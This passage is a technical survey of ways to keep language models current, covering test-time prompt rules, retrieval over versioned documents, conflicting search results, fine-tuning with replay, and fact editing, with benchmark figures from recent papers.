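Generalized Prompt Optimization produces a prompt that stays fixed until someone runs the method again. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, instead store written rules as questions arrive. Their method needs no correct answers and works through an API:

1. Find up to 30 rules about what to do and 30 about what to avoid, choosing those whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and add them to the prompt.
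2. Answer the original question, then reword it in four ways and answer each version.
3. Treat the most common answer as right and the others as wrong. If all five differ, write no rule.
4. From each group, select the response with the highest average token probability, as measured by perplexity.
5. Have the model compare the two responses and write one rule of each kind for later questions.

One problem asked how many slices of pizza Henry and three friends would each get. The model wrote a rule to include everyone mentioned when dividing a total, and another to avoid counting only the friends.

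Adding the rules to the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 39.0% to 44.9%. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, its accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.5%, but simply asking the model to reason step by step reached 85.8%. Qwen3-235B gained more over that simpler prompt, scoring 95.5% with the rules and 89.1% with step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 25 of the 30 problems in a 2024 maths competition with the rules, up from 20. On GSM8k, randomly chosen rules worked almost as well as relevant ones (87.4% against 87.5%), so the rules seem to act as general advice about solving problems.

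Errors can build up in this process. If four of the five answers share a mistake, the method treats the mistake as correct and the correct answer as something to avoid. The resulting rules are then added to the prompts for similar questions, which makes the same mistake more likely to be the majority answer again. Zheng and colleagues did not see accuracy collapse in this way, even with a 3-billion-parameter model, whose GSM8k accuracy rose from 69.9% to 83.1%. But that model already answered most of the questions correctly, so the majority answer was usually right. Voting also cannot correct an outdated fact that all five answers repeat.

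Voting still worked better than having the model judge its own answers. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the vote with a model acting as judge, accuracy on GSM8k was 82.6%, almost the same as without rules.

### When a better score reflects style

Open-ended questions have no single answer to vote on, so the method treats the half of the responses closest to the model's default answer as good. In geography, agriculture, medicine and finance, this raised the average ROUGE-Lsum score, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer, from 0.173 to 0.219. One rule from the finance questions discouraged explanations and legal caveats that the user had not requested. Such a rule can raise the score by making answers shorter without making them more accurate.

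ROUGE-L, a closely related score, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It divides the sequence's length by the length of each text and combines the two fractions into an F1 score. If the reference is "Kendrick Lamar headlined the halftime show", the correct answer "Kendrick Lamar" scores 0.50. The wrong answer "Bruno Mars headlined the halftime show" scores 0.67, because four of its six words match.

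In tests of HiFi-RAG, a system that searches the web before answering, a better prompt raised the score five times as much as adding search did, although the prompt added no recent facts. Nuengsigkapian used 100 questions meant to require knowledge from after February 2025 and ran them on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training cutoff was January 2025. Given only the question and a 200-word limit, the model scored 0.202 on ROUGE-L. The better prompt raised this to 0.277 without search, and adding search raised it to 0.292. The system's drafting instructions specify one to four sentences with no introduction, which probably made the answers more like the reference answers in length and style.

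A later step supports this explanation. The full system revised each answer to match the style and length of three samples, which raised the score from 0.290 to 0.318, almost twice the gain from adding search. Gemini 3.0 had written both the samples and the reference answers. In other tests, a check for invented claims improved the answers in Nuengsigkapian's judgement but lowered their scores.

Some of the questions also did not require knowledge from after the cutoff. Nuengsigkapian attributes two of the model's failures to the cutoff, but the name of the 2025 Super Bowl halftime performer had been public since September 2024, and the delay of the Artemis II moon mission since December 2024. Counting correct facts would be a better measure of how much search helped than comparing wording.

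### The cost of a prompt change

A date adds a few tokens to each request, but examples and rules can add thousands. Five examples of 200 tokens each add 1,000 tokens, or 10 million a day for a service with 10,000 daily requests. In Zheng and colleagues' method, 60 rules as long as those about the pizzas would add roughly 2,000 words to the prompt, and the model reads them for each of its five answers. The method took 4.1 seconds with its steps run in parallel and 10.25 seconds in sequence, compared with 2.05 seconds for a single call.

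Every change also needs testing on both familiar and new inputs. Testing the old and new prompts on the same labelled questions makes the comparison more precise, because only questions where their results differ affect it. If a new prompt corrects 30 of 400 answers and spoils 10, accuracy rises by 5 points. If the two prompts were equally accurate, a split that uneven would occur well under 1% of the time. The operator then needs to reset any threshold for withholding answers, since the old one may no longer keep errors under the limit.

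A prompt that gains new rules after every question changes too often for this kind of test. One solution is to collect new rules separately and test them in batches before adding them to the prompt. This delays the benefit of each rule, but it lets the operator remove wrong ones before they affect later answers.

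## Retrieving current documents

Instructions and examples give a model a new fact only if someone has written that fact into the prompt. Retrieval automates this with software that searches a collection of documents or the web for each question and adds what it finds to the prompt before the model answers. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It does not change the model's weights, so a new document can affect answers as soon as the software has indexed it.

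Retrieval can fail even when the right document is in the collection. Suppose a shop extended its returns period from 30 to 60 days on 1 September and left the old policy on its internal website. In December, a customer asks the shop's chatbot, "How long do I have to send this back?" The chatbot has to write a search query, search the index, rank the results, select passages and answer. A mistake at any of these steps can lead it to answer "30 days".

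### From the question to the answer

The customer mentions neither returns nor a policy, so a language model usually rewrites the customer's words, perhaps as "returns policy time limit". It may also add a date, and a model whose training data ended in 2025 may add the wrong year.

Question rewriting has to suit the search method. *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 search methods on 1,730 long questions about dates and periods from the Stack Exchange forums. Each method was scored from 0 to 100 on how high it ranked the relevant documents in its first ten results. Adding reasoning written by GPT-4o to the question raised the score of ReasonIR, a search model built for such questions, by 13.7 points. BM25, which matches words, scored 10.8 with the original questions, but its score fell to between 4.3 and 6.2 when any of six models added reasoning, because the extra text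 diluted the useful words.

The search usually compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Changing "30" to "60" barely alters a page's embedding. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives a policy amended in this way as an example of two texts that a similarity search cannot tell apart. The old page might score 0.80 and the new one 0.79, so the search would rank the old page first. Dates in the question help less than one might expect. When Abdallah and colleagues removed all time expressions from their questions, scores fell by only 2.2 points on average, although the questions averaged about 300 words and so gave the search many other clues.

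Ranking matters because the system passes only the first few results to the model. If the 30-day rule also appears in a list of common questions, a training guide and three old emails, they can fill all five places and keep the new policy out of the prompt. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that scores each result against the question and reorders the results. It can favour the new policy only if its input includes when each document applied.

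The software also cuts long documents into passages, which can separate "60 days" from a heading that limits the rule to online orders. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) found in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* that Google's short summaries of search results often left out such context. For a question about when Toyota first came out, the summaries gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. Only the full articles made clear that the dates were for different events in the company's history.

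Supplying whole documents avoids this problem but adds text about other periods. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, asked older models questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014, and gave them the person's Wikipedia page from soon after that date. Without documents, Llama-3.1-70B answered 62% of the questions correctly. On those questions, it was right 83% of the time with the whole page and 92% of the time with the 12 best-matching passages. On the questions it had first got wrong, it was right 65% of the time with the whole page and 78% with the passages.

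Finally, if the model receives both versions of the returns policy, its answer to the customer may follow the old one or give the period as "30 or 60 days".

### Dates and versions in the index

The simplest remedy is to delete the old policy from the index whenever the shop publishes a new one. This works as long as nobody asks about the past. A customer who bought something in July may need the old rule, and a manager who asks what changed needs both versions. On the open web, the operator cannot delete old pages.

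The operator can instead keep every version and record when it was in force. The search then considers only passages for which

valid from ≤ date the question is about < valid until

Only the 60-day policy passes this test for December, and only the 30-day policy passes it for July. The system has to work out the date from the question, or use today's date if the question gives none.

Xu includes time in the ranking score instead of using it as a strict filter. One version of the score is 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × time score. The time score is 0.05 for a document that is no longer in force, and 2^(−age in days / 30) for one that is. With the similarities above, the expired policy scores 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50. The new policy scores 0.67 when it is 30 days old, so it comes first. But at 180 days its time score has fallen below 0.02 and its total to 0.48, so the expired policy comes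 first again. The formula lowers a document's score as it ages, even while it is still in force. That may suit news, but a policy can remain valid for years, so a filter is safer.

Even so, adding the time score raised the share of questions with a correct top result from 31.2% to 66.7% in Xu's test, which used 60 invented company rules with four versions each. On questions about the current rule, the share with an outdated top result fell from 35% to 6.7%. A fuller method, which also scored each document's trustworthiness and its links to others, gave a correct top result for only 61.7% of questions. The test was small and synthetic, and the first search used word frequencies rather than embeddings, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real collections.

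Linking the versions of a document lets a system also answer questions about which versions exist and what changed between them. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) uses a language model to read each document's title and version number, then links the versions in order. It also stores the changes between consecutive versions, taken from published change logs or from a comparison of the texts. A model classifies each question as being about the content of a version, the list of versions or a change between them. The system then searches only the relevant version or follows the links.

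On 100 questions about software documentation, VersionRAG answered 90% correctly with DeepSeek-R1 70B, compared with 58% for plain retrieval and 64% for GraphRAG, which links related concepts but not successive versions. Most of the 32-point lead over plain retrieval came from questions about which versions existed (13 points) and questions about changes (9 points), rather than from choosing the right version of a passage. Another 9 points came from 20 questions about the content of a named version, on which accuracy rose from 55% to 100%. On the 40 ordinary questions, the two systems differed by one answer.

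These results also depend on the model that reads the questions and documents. With Llama 3 8B, VersionRAG scored 55% and plain retrieval 47%. Even the larger model correctly answered only six of the ten questions that required detecting changes that no change log mentioned.

If the first results are incomplete, the model can search again. For example, it might find a notice that the returns policy has changed, then search for the new policy by name. This process, often called agentic search, continues until the model judges that it has enough evidence or reaches a limit. Searching again can make up for a poor first query, but each round adds documents that may conflict.

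### Locating the failure

A score for the whole system does not show which step failed. On Daily Oracle, for instance, recent news articles often raised accuracy without stopping its decline, and the scores alone cannot tell a search that missed the right article from a model that misused it. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, separate these causes with a set of tests called TREK. For each wrong answer, they do the following:

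1. Check whether the search results contained the pages known to support the correct answer, or other pages with the same information. If not, a judge model decides whether the queries were poor or whether good queries failed to find the evidence.
2. Give the model only the correct evidence and ask again. If it still fails, the fault is in interpretation, such as misreading a table.
3. If it succeeds, ask again with the original search results, adding any correct evidence that was missing. If it now fails, the other documents distracted it.

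If a chatbot answers "60 days" when given only the new policy but "30 days" when also given the old pages, the fault is distraction. The second and third steps happen even if the search missed something, so one answer can have two faults.

Hu and colleagues took 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing datasets. The table gives accuracy at high reasoning effort for six of the 13 models they tested.

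| Model | Training cutoff | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | August 2025 | 35.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Not stated | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | January 2025 | 15.3% | 17.4% |

These models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models, so the figures may understate what current systems can do. GPT-5.4 scored high without search partly because its training data probably covered many of the answers, as 91 of the questions concern 2025 and only 21 concern 2026. Search also does little for a model that cannot use it well. Gemma-4-31B gained about three correct answers out of 144, while Qwen3.8-27B gained 34 with the same search tool.

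For the two most accurate systems, most failures came after retrieval. Among the reviewed failures of GPT-5.4, 88.9% involved interpretation or distraction, and 27.8% involved the query or the search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was more common than faulty interpretation, and Hu and colleagues conclude that conflicting evidence is now the main bottleneck. Two people checked the automatic diagnoses and agreed with nearly all of them.

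The conclusion rests on few cases. The percentages and significance tests imply 18 reviewed failures out of about 43 recorded errors for GPT-5.4, and 26 out of about 51 for Gemini. Some recorded errors were not the models' fault, because the datasets' reference answers were wrong. Of the reference mistakes that Hu and colleagues examined, 76% arose because the correct answer had changed since the reference was written, so a model that found the newer fact would be marked wrong.

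### What misleads a model that has the right document

To find out which documents distract models, Hu and colleagues gave models the correct evidence together with fixed sets of other documents. Some were outdated, and others were off target, meaning that they covered a similar subject but did not meet the question's conditions, such as a page about American returns when the customer is in France. The researchers preferred off-target pages newer than the correct one, so that choosing the latest page would not work. They also planted false documents, made by putting new dates on outdated pages or changing names in correct ones.

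The number and length of the documents were similar throughout. The table shows accuracy when the models answered directly, and when they first judged each document and discarded unsuitable ones.

| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4-mini, direct | GPT-5.4-mini, filtered | Qwen3.8-27B, direct | Qwen3.8-27B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evidence only | 70.8% | – | 70.1% | – |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 64.6% |
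| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.8% | 58.3% |
| With false documents too, web addresses shown | 43.1% | 57.6% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| The same, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% | 34.7% | 43.1% |

Outdated pages alone lowered both models' scores by about 6 points, so the models could usually pick the newest version when there were no other distracting documents. Adding off-target pages increased GPT-5.4-mini's drop to 15 points. This second result is probably the best guide to ordinary web search, because those documents were real. The false documents lowered scores more, but hiding their web addresses may have made the right answer to some questions impossible to identify. Two people checked 30 questions and found no such cases.

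The first row also shows that better search cannot eliminate every failure. Given only the correct evidence, both models still failed on about three questions in ten, although some of those failures must be due to outdated reference answers.

Filtering recovered 14 to 16 points of accuracy when the false documents had visible addresses, some as obviously fake as "totally-real-news.info". It slightly lowered accuracy when the documents included only outdated and off-target pages. Filtering is therefore worth the extra model calls when strangers can add documents to the collection, but little evidence supports it when a company controls its own collection. Hu and colleagues also tried reranking by subject and date, and extracting each document's answer, date and source for comparison. Neither method raised these two models' accuracy by more than 3 points in any setting, and accuracy fell by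 as much as 8 points.

Extracting facts worked better than supplying passages for older, smaller models. Özer and Yıldız turned Wikipedia pages into short records of subject, relation, value and date, and had the model answer from the matching records. If we combine their results for questions the models initially got right and wrong, Llama-3-8B answered about 87% correctly from records and 79% from passages, while Llama-3.1-70B answered about 87% correctly from either. The records may help mainly because a weak model doesn't have to read difficult text.

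Models also rely heavily on the labels attached to documents. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of true and false documents lowered it by 23.6 points. An index should therefore record when a policy took effect, not when someone last saved the file. Otherwise, correcting a spelling mistake in the 30-day policy could make it look newer than the 60-day one.

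### Instructions for handling conflicts

Preferring the newest document is the wrong way to resolve many conflicts. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions, each with about nine search results. Trained annotators classified whether and how the results for each question disagreed. The results agreed for 161 questions, gave different but compatible answers for 115, expressed opposing opinions or research findings for 115, included outdated information for 62, and included misinformation for only five. The researchers chose questions likely to cause disagreement, so these proportions don't represent everyday search.

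Each kind of conflict calls for a different response:

- Compatible answers should be combined, for instance by giving the returns periods for both online and shop purchases.
- Opposing opinions need a neutral account of the disagreement.
- Outdated information should give way to the current fact, with the old one mentioned only if it helps.
- Misinformation should be left out.

Models from 2024 and 2025 often could not tell which kind of conflict they faced. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 65.3% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 59.2%, while always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35%. Even so, the share of responses that took the right form rose by 9 points on average when models classified the conflict before answering, and by 24 points when they were given the correct classification.

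Most of this gain has little to do with outdated facts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, the two-step prompt raised the score on opposing opinions from 36.2% to 73.3%. On questions with outdated or false sources, the score rose only from 74.2% to 75.8%, or one more response out of 67, and the share of answers containing the correct fact did not improve. For the returns question, a more specific instruction is likely to help more. It would tell the model to use the policy in force on the date of purchase, check that this policy covers the customer's type of order, and report any conflict between current policies.

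### Whether search or reasoning is the bottleneck

Retrieval sometimes makes answers worse. Abdallah and colleagues had Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024, answer their Stack Exchange questions and had GPT-4o score how much of the reference answer each response covered. Llama scored 77.3 out of 100 without documents. It scored 73.8 with BM25, 74.8 with the embedding model BGE, and 75.6 with DiVeR, the best of the 12 search methods. It scored 80.5 with the documents that annotators had selected as relevant.

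Search was the weak point in this test, since better documents turned a loss into a gain. But the test is weak evidence of how much retrieval helps with facts that a model lacks, because Llama could have learned much of the material in training. Only 162 of the 1,730 questions concern 2020 or later, and 806 concern years before 1900. Even ideal documents added only 3.2 points.

Hu and colleagues cite earlier research that, unlike their own study, also found retrieval to be the main bottleneck. Differences in search quality may explain much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues traced failures for the two most accurate systems, both of which used OpenAI's search tools. When they gave GPT-5.4 other search tools, its accuracy fell from 70.1% to 43.1% with Claude's, 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, all below the 48.6% it reached without searching. Some of that drop may be due to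 how OpenAI trained the model to use its own tool, because Qwen3.8-27B improved with all four. Still, someone who traced GPT-5.4's failures with DuckDuckGo might well attribute them to the search.

The choice of questions also matters. Sixty-four of the 144 questions come from SealQA, whose writers revised each question until leading models consistently failed. This probably favours questions where a search finds many plausible but conflicting pages. In a collection of near-identical manuals, by contrast, the main difficulty is finding the right version, so Huwiler and colleagues could gain a lot by changing only the index and the search.

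Studies also count failures differently. Some attribute each failure only to the earliest faulty step, so an answer with both a search fault and a reasoning fault counts as a search failure. Counting this way would not by itself reverse the result for GPT-5.4 or Gemini, because only about a quarter of their reviewed failures had any fault before the reasoning stage.

A fair comparison would test the same questions and models with several search tools, and measure accuracy on three sets of documents: the search results, the search results with any missing evidence added, and the correct evidence alone. Suppose a model scores 50%, 65% and 75% on these. Missing evidence then lowers accuracy by 15 points, and distraction from the other documents lowers it by 10. Each test would need several runs, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. An operator can run this comparison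 on a few hundred of its own questions to decide whether to improve the index or the model.

### What retrieval costs

Building an index costs little if a language model doesn't have to read every page at length. To index 34 files totalling more than 700 pages, VersionRAG used 186,000 input tokens, which cost $0.17 and took 25 minutes with DeepSeek-R1 70B. GraphRAG used 2.97 million tokens, which cost $6.67 and took more than five hours. Plain retrieval is cheaper still, because it only computes embeddings. Systems can also re-embed only the passages that changed. In Xu's simulation, this reduced new embeddings per edit from 4.35 to one, though Xu assumed that a plain system would needlessly re-embed the old versions as well.

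The larger expense comes with each question. In the TREK experiments, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort read about 41,000 input tokens per question with search and about 100 without it, and search raised the cost per question from roughly 4 cents to 8 cents. Gemini 3.1 Pro read about 213,000 tokens per question with search, which raised its cost from 3 cents to 49. At 10,000 questions a day, Gemini would cost about $4,900 a day with search and $340 without it. The whole comparison of models with and without search cost an estimated $50 in search fees and $250 in tokens.

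Some sources also charge for access. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how to spend a limited budget on them. It gave each source a simulated price of 0, 1 or 4, depending on how hard it was to access, and compared five fixed rules for choosing passages. No rule was best throughout. The largest of the seven budgets tested gave the best result in only 6 of 25 combinations of rule and dataset with Qwen3-8B, and in 4 of 25 with Llama-3.1-8B. Each dataset had only 100 questions, so some of the differences between budgets are due to chance, but there was no sign that a larger budget reliably helped.

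One method lets the model decide after each passage whether to retrieve another. On short factual questions from Google searches, Qwen3-8B read 2.5 passages on average with this method and scored 49.9 on F1. The best fixed rule, which could supply up to 30 passages, scored 45.2. The margin of error was nearly 9 points, so the reduction in passages is better established than the gain in accuracy. On questions that combined facts from several documents, the method scored 30.3 and the best fixed rule scored 40.9. The method could only use the original question as its query, so it could not search separately for each fact.

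Llama-3.1-8B was much worse at stopping retrieval at the right time. It retrieved an average of 12.5 passages for the short factual questions and scored 46.8. On medical exam questions, raising its budget from 20 to 30 increased its average use from 18.4 to 27.0, while its score fell from 60 to 56.

Stopping the search late also delays the answer, because the model must read one result before choosing the next search. Qwen3-8B took about 3.5 steps per short factual question and Llama 13.7. At two seconds a step, the customer would wait about 7 seconds with Qwen3-8B and 27 with Llama. An operator can cap the number of steps. If one current policy page answers the question, a date filter and a single search may be enough.

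## Fine-tuning, editing facts and learning from incoming inputs

With retrieval, the model has to read the documents again for every question. Training does most of that work beforehand. It can also teach the model patterns that no single document contains, such as how a bank sorts requests into 77 categories. Fine-tuning on labelled examples, editing single facts, and training on the incoming questions themselves are all smaller updates than a new round of pretraining.

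### Fine-tuning on labelled examples

For each labelled example, fine-tuning computes a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, which is 1.61 when p is 20% and 0.22 when p is 80%.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this cheaper. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

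W′ = W + (a / r) × B × A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and a is a scaling constant. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before fine-tuning.

Saeed and colleagues added rank-16 matrices to all the linear layers of their small decision models. These matrices take up 40 megabytes for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 132 megabytes for the 4-billion-parameter one, so an operator can keep every past version and switch back if an update goes wrong. Training the smaller model on 2,000 examples from the four in-distribution tasks took 11 minutes on a modest graphics processor. Its average accuracy on shifted data rose from 57.5% to 64.2%, but its accuracy on the bank's requests rose by less than a percentage point. The larger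 model's average accuracy on shifted data did not improve. A model usually needs labelled examples of an unfamiliar task to learn it.

Fine-tuning can also damage what the model already does well, because old and new tasks share the same weights. One protection is replay, which mixes older examples into the new training data. Another is a penalty for departing from the old model:

total loss = loss on new examples + λ × Σ p_old ln(p_old / p_new)

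The sum over possible next tokens is called the KL divergence, and it is zero when the two models agree. If the old model gave two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% and the new one gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.37. A larger λ keeps the new model closer to the old one.

The damage may not show up in an accuracy score. When Saeed and colleagues removed this penalty, accuracy on familiar tasks stayed at about 80%. However, in 85 of 100 free-text replies, the model kept writing after giving the number of its chosen option, which it never did with the penalty.

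### Several updates in a row

A deployed model may need many updates, each of which can undo earlier ones. To test this, Saeed and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models four batches of data in turn: the bank's requests, more familiar data as a control, financial tweets, and customer requests that often fitted no listed intent. Each batch had 300 training examples. Their method, SHIFT-JEV, handles a batch as follows:

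1. Estimate the severity of the shift, from 0 to 1, from how unusual the inputs are and how far accuracy has dropped.
2. Train once through the new examples, mixed with older ones equal to 30% of their number. Half of the stored older examples are ones the model only just got right, and the rest are random.
3. Penalize departures from the model as it was before this batch, with a weight of e^(−1.5 × severity). The weight is 1 when there is no shift and 0.22 for the most severe shift, which lets the model change more. A second penalty protects its answers to the stored examples and grows with severity.
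4. Keep the update only if it passes a test on held-out examples.

The comparison included five simpler methods. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Learning without forgetting penalizes changes in the previous model's predictions on the new examples. The table shows final accuracy, averaged over familiar data and the three new tasks.

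| Method | 0.6B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.7% | 81.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 66.5% | 81.0% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 66.3% | 80.3% |
| Replay | 66.7% | 80.3% |
| Learning without forgetting | 68.1% | 81.0% |
| SHIFT-JEV | 70.5% | 79.9% |

On the smaller model, SHIFT-JEV beat every other method in all three runs. On the larger one, it scored 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than the others, but no difference was statistically significant. Updating the models mattered more than the choice of method. The two models had averaged roughly 52% and 73% on the same kinds of data before the updates, and even plain fine-tuning added about 15 and 8 points.

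Forgetting was also mild. With plain fine-tuning, the smaller model lost about one point on earlier tasks and the larger model lost none. But the test covered only four short LoRA runs, and a model that goes through dozens of updates may forget more.

SHIFT-JEV's lead on the smaller model came mostly from the bank's requests, where it reached 54.7% and the other methods 42% to 46%. Removing replay lowered its average by 4.8 points, and holding the penalty's weight constant lowered it by 3.3. Replay alone did no better than plain fine-tuning, so these parts seem to help mainly in combination. Saeed and colleagues arrived at the design after earlier versions failed on the same benchmark, which may have given it an advantage.

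Training on all four batches took only 12 minutes for the smaller model and 18 for the larger. Labeling is the greater burden, because each batch needed 300 labeled examples for training and another 260 to test the update and set a new threshold for withholding answers.

### Writing one fact into the weights

Fine-tuning a model to correct one fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, can also change its other answers. Fact editing, also called knowledge or model editing, tries to change only that answer. Locate-and-edit methods first look for the layers the model relies on to recall facts, then change a weight matrix in those layers.

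In such a layer, a matrix W turns an input vector h into an output W × h. Here h is the model's internal representation of the company in the question. The editor calculates v, the change in output that would make the new name more probable. It then looks for a small matrix Δ to add to W so that Δ × h is close to v. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, describe a family of editors that do this by ridge regression, which for one fact means minimizing

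‖Δh − v‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

A fact can be edited by adding to a weight matrix the update Δ that minimizes ‖Δh − v‖² + λ‖Δ‖²_F, where h is the matrix's input for that fact and v is the desired change in its output. The first term makes the edit work, and the second keeps the matrix from changing too much. The solution is Δ = v hᵀ / (‖h‖² + λ).

This formula also explains the side effects. For any other input g, the output changes by v × (h · g) / (‖h‖² + λ). If g is at right angles to h, its output stays the same. If the two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, and λ is negligible, the output for g changes by 60% as much as the output for h. That helps if g comes from a rewording of the same question but is harmful if it comes from a question about another company. After thousands of edits, many small unwanted changes can add up.

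Researchers evaluate methods for editing facts by their reliability, generality and locality. Reliability is the share of questions about edited facts that get the new answer, and generality is the share of reworded versions that do. Locality is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same. Some researchers also test whether the model can reason from the new fact, for example by answering where a company's chief executive was born after an edit changes who holds the job.

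### What happens after thousands of edits

Early editing methods were designed to make one edit or one large batch of edits. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, made 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B one after another. The first three columns of figures come from ZSRE, a set of short factual questions. The last column is the score on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing would give about 25%.

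| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28.5% | 27.0% | 100% | 68.1% |
| Fine-tuning on each fact | 14.0% | 11.9% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| ROME | 4.2% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 26.9% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 3.2% | 23.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 91.4% | 57.3% | 37.9% | 36.6% |
| LightEdit | 95.4% | 94.8% | 99.7% | 68.0% |

ROME edits one layer, and MEMIT spreads each edit over several. With both methods, the model lost the new facts and most of its other abilities. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that should not disturb existing knowledge. With it, the model kept most of the new facts, but most of its unrelated answers still changed and its exam score fell most of the way to chance.

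LightEdit, proposed by Jung and colleagues, avoids the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged. It stores each new fact as text and retrieves the five that best match a question. A small classifier discards the irrelevant ones, then LightEdit adds the rest to the prompt and makes the model less likely to begin with its old answer. This is a form of retrieval, and its success is a reason to doubt that facts which change often belong in the weights.

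Other recent editors do change the weights and keep working over far longer sequences of edits. Ma and colleagues trace this to one shared step, which they call lifelong normalization. For each edit, the editor takes the layer's input and the gradient, the direction in which the layer's output should move. It subtracts the running average over all edits so far, which removes whatever the edits have in common, so each change depends more on its own fact and interferes less with the others. It then divides by the running standard deviation, which keeps any one change from being very large.

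The averages become more accurate as edits accumulate, which would explain why later edits worked better when the editor had already made the earlier ones than when it started halfway through the list. Ma and colleagues therefore designed their editor, StableEdit, to begin with some practice edits.

WikiBigEdit is a large benchmark of factual updates that Thede and colleagues published in 2025. On this benchmark, about 17,000 edits with StableEdit raised Llama-3-8B's score from 24.9% to 81.2% on the edited questions and from 35.5% to 76.0% on rewordings. MEMIT scored close to zero on both. After 500,000 edits, StableEdit's scores were 72.4% and 66.9%. At a tenth of a second per edit, this would take about 14 hours.

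Two details complicate this success. Ma and colleagues report that performance collapsed when they removed normalization from StableEdit. On Mistral-7B, however, every score they give for both versions was then within 0.1 points of the unedited model's, so the editor had stopped changing the model rather than damaging it. The score for unrelated questions also rose with editing, from 38.9% to 53.8% after 500,000 edits to Llama. This score probably measures correctness, since a measure of unchanged answers would have started at 100%. The rise suggests that the edits also taught the model the benchmark's style of answering.

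The usual way of scoring edits also overstates their success. Many studies use teacher forcing, in which the software gives the model the correct earlier tokens when checking each later one. Suppose the new answer is "Maria Lopez" and the model would have written "John Smith". The software marks the first word wrong, then supplies "Maria". The model may well then produce "Lopez" and get half the credit. Yang and colleagues criticized this practice in 2025.

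Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, compared editing reliability under teacher forcing with reliability when the model wrote its own answers, after a long sequence of edits to Llama-3.1-8B. Reliability dropped from 91.2% to 60.4% with AlphaEdit and from 93.7% to 83.0% with their own editor, GLIME. GLIME replays earlier edits and also trains on pairs of better and worse responses to unrelated prompts, which helps preserve the model's general writing.

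GLIME and AlphaEdit did poorly when a question needed the new fact as one step in a longer chain, answering 18.4% and 7.9% of these correctly. StableEdit has a similar weakness. On Mistral-7B, it scored 78.9% on the edited questions but 37.2% on multi-step ones, only about 7 points more than the version whose edits had no effect. A team that edits facts should therefore test follow-up questions and let the model answer freely.

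### Whether edits survive later fine-tuning

An edited model may later need fine-tuning for another purpose. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) tested whether the edits last when this happens. Wen and Zhang chose 50 facts that GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, gave with high confidence, and replaced each with a false one. One edit made Apple the developer of Windows Mobile. They then fine-tuned the edited model on web text, other facts, film reviews or instructions, leaving out anything related to the edits.

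Fine-tuning generally made the model forget edited facts more often than facts from pretraining. Editing had already reduced the share of other known facts the model could recall from 100% to about 80%, but fine-tuning barely reduced it further. Edits made with MALMEN, which trains a second network to calculate the changes, survived about as well as pretrained facts in three of the four tasks. Edits made with ROME were especially fragile, except when the fine-tuning data had the same sentence format as the edits.

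Freezing layers during fine-tuning helped GPT-2 XL retain facts that had been edited in one of its early layers. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only the layers after the fortieth, out of 48, the model retained edited and pretrained facts equally well. When they fine-tuned just five layers, retention was worst if those five were centred on the edited layer.

A false replacement for a well-known fact may be easier to lose than a true update, so the size of the effect may differ in practice. Llama3-8B gave similar results after instruction tuning, though. It is probably safest to fine-tune first and edit afterwards. A team that has to fine-tune an edited model should keep a list of its edits and retest them all.

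### Learning from unlabelled inputs

Fine-tuning needs labels and editing needs a list of changed facts, but a deployed model receives plenty of text with neither. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, train a model on the incoming questions alone. The aim is to lower each question's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text:

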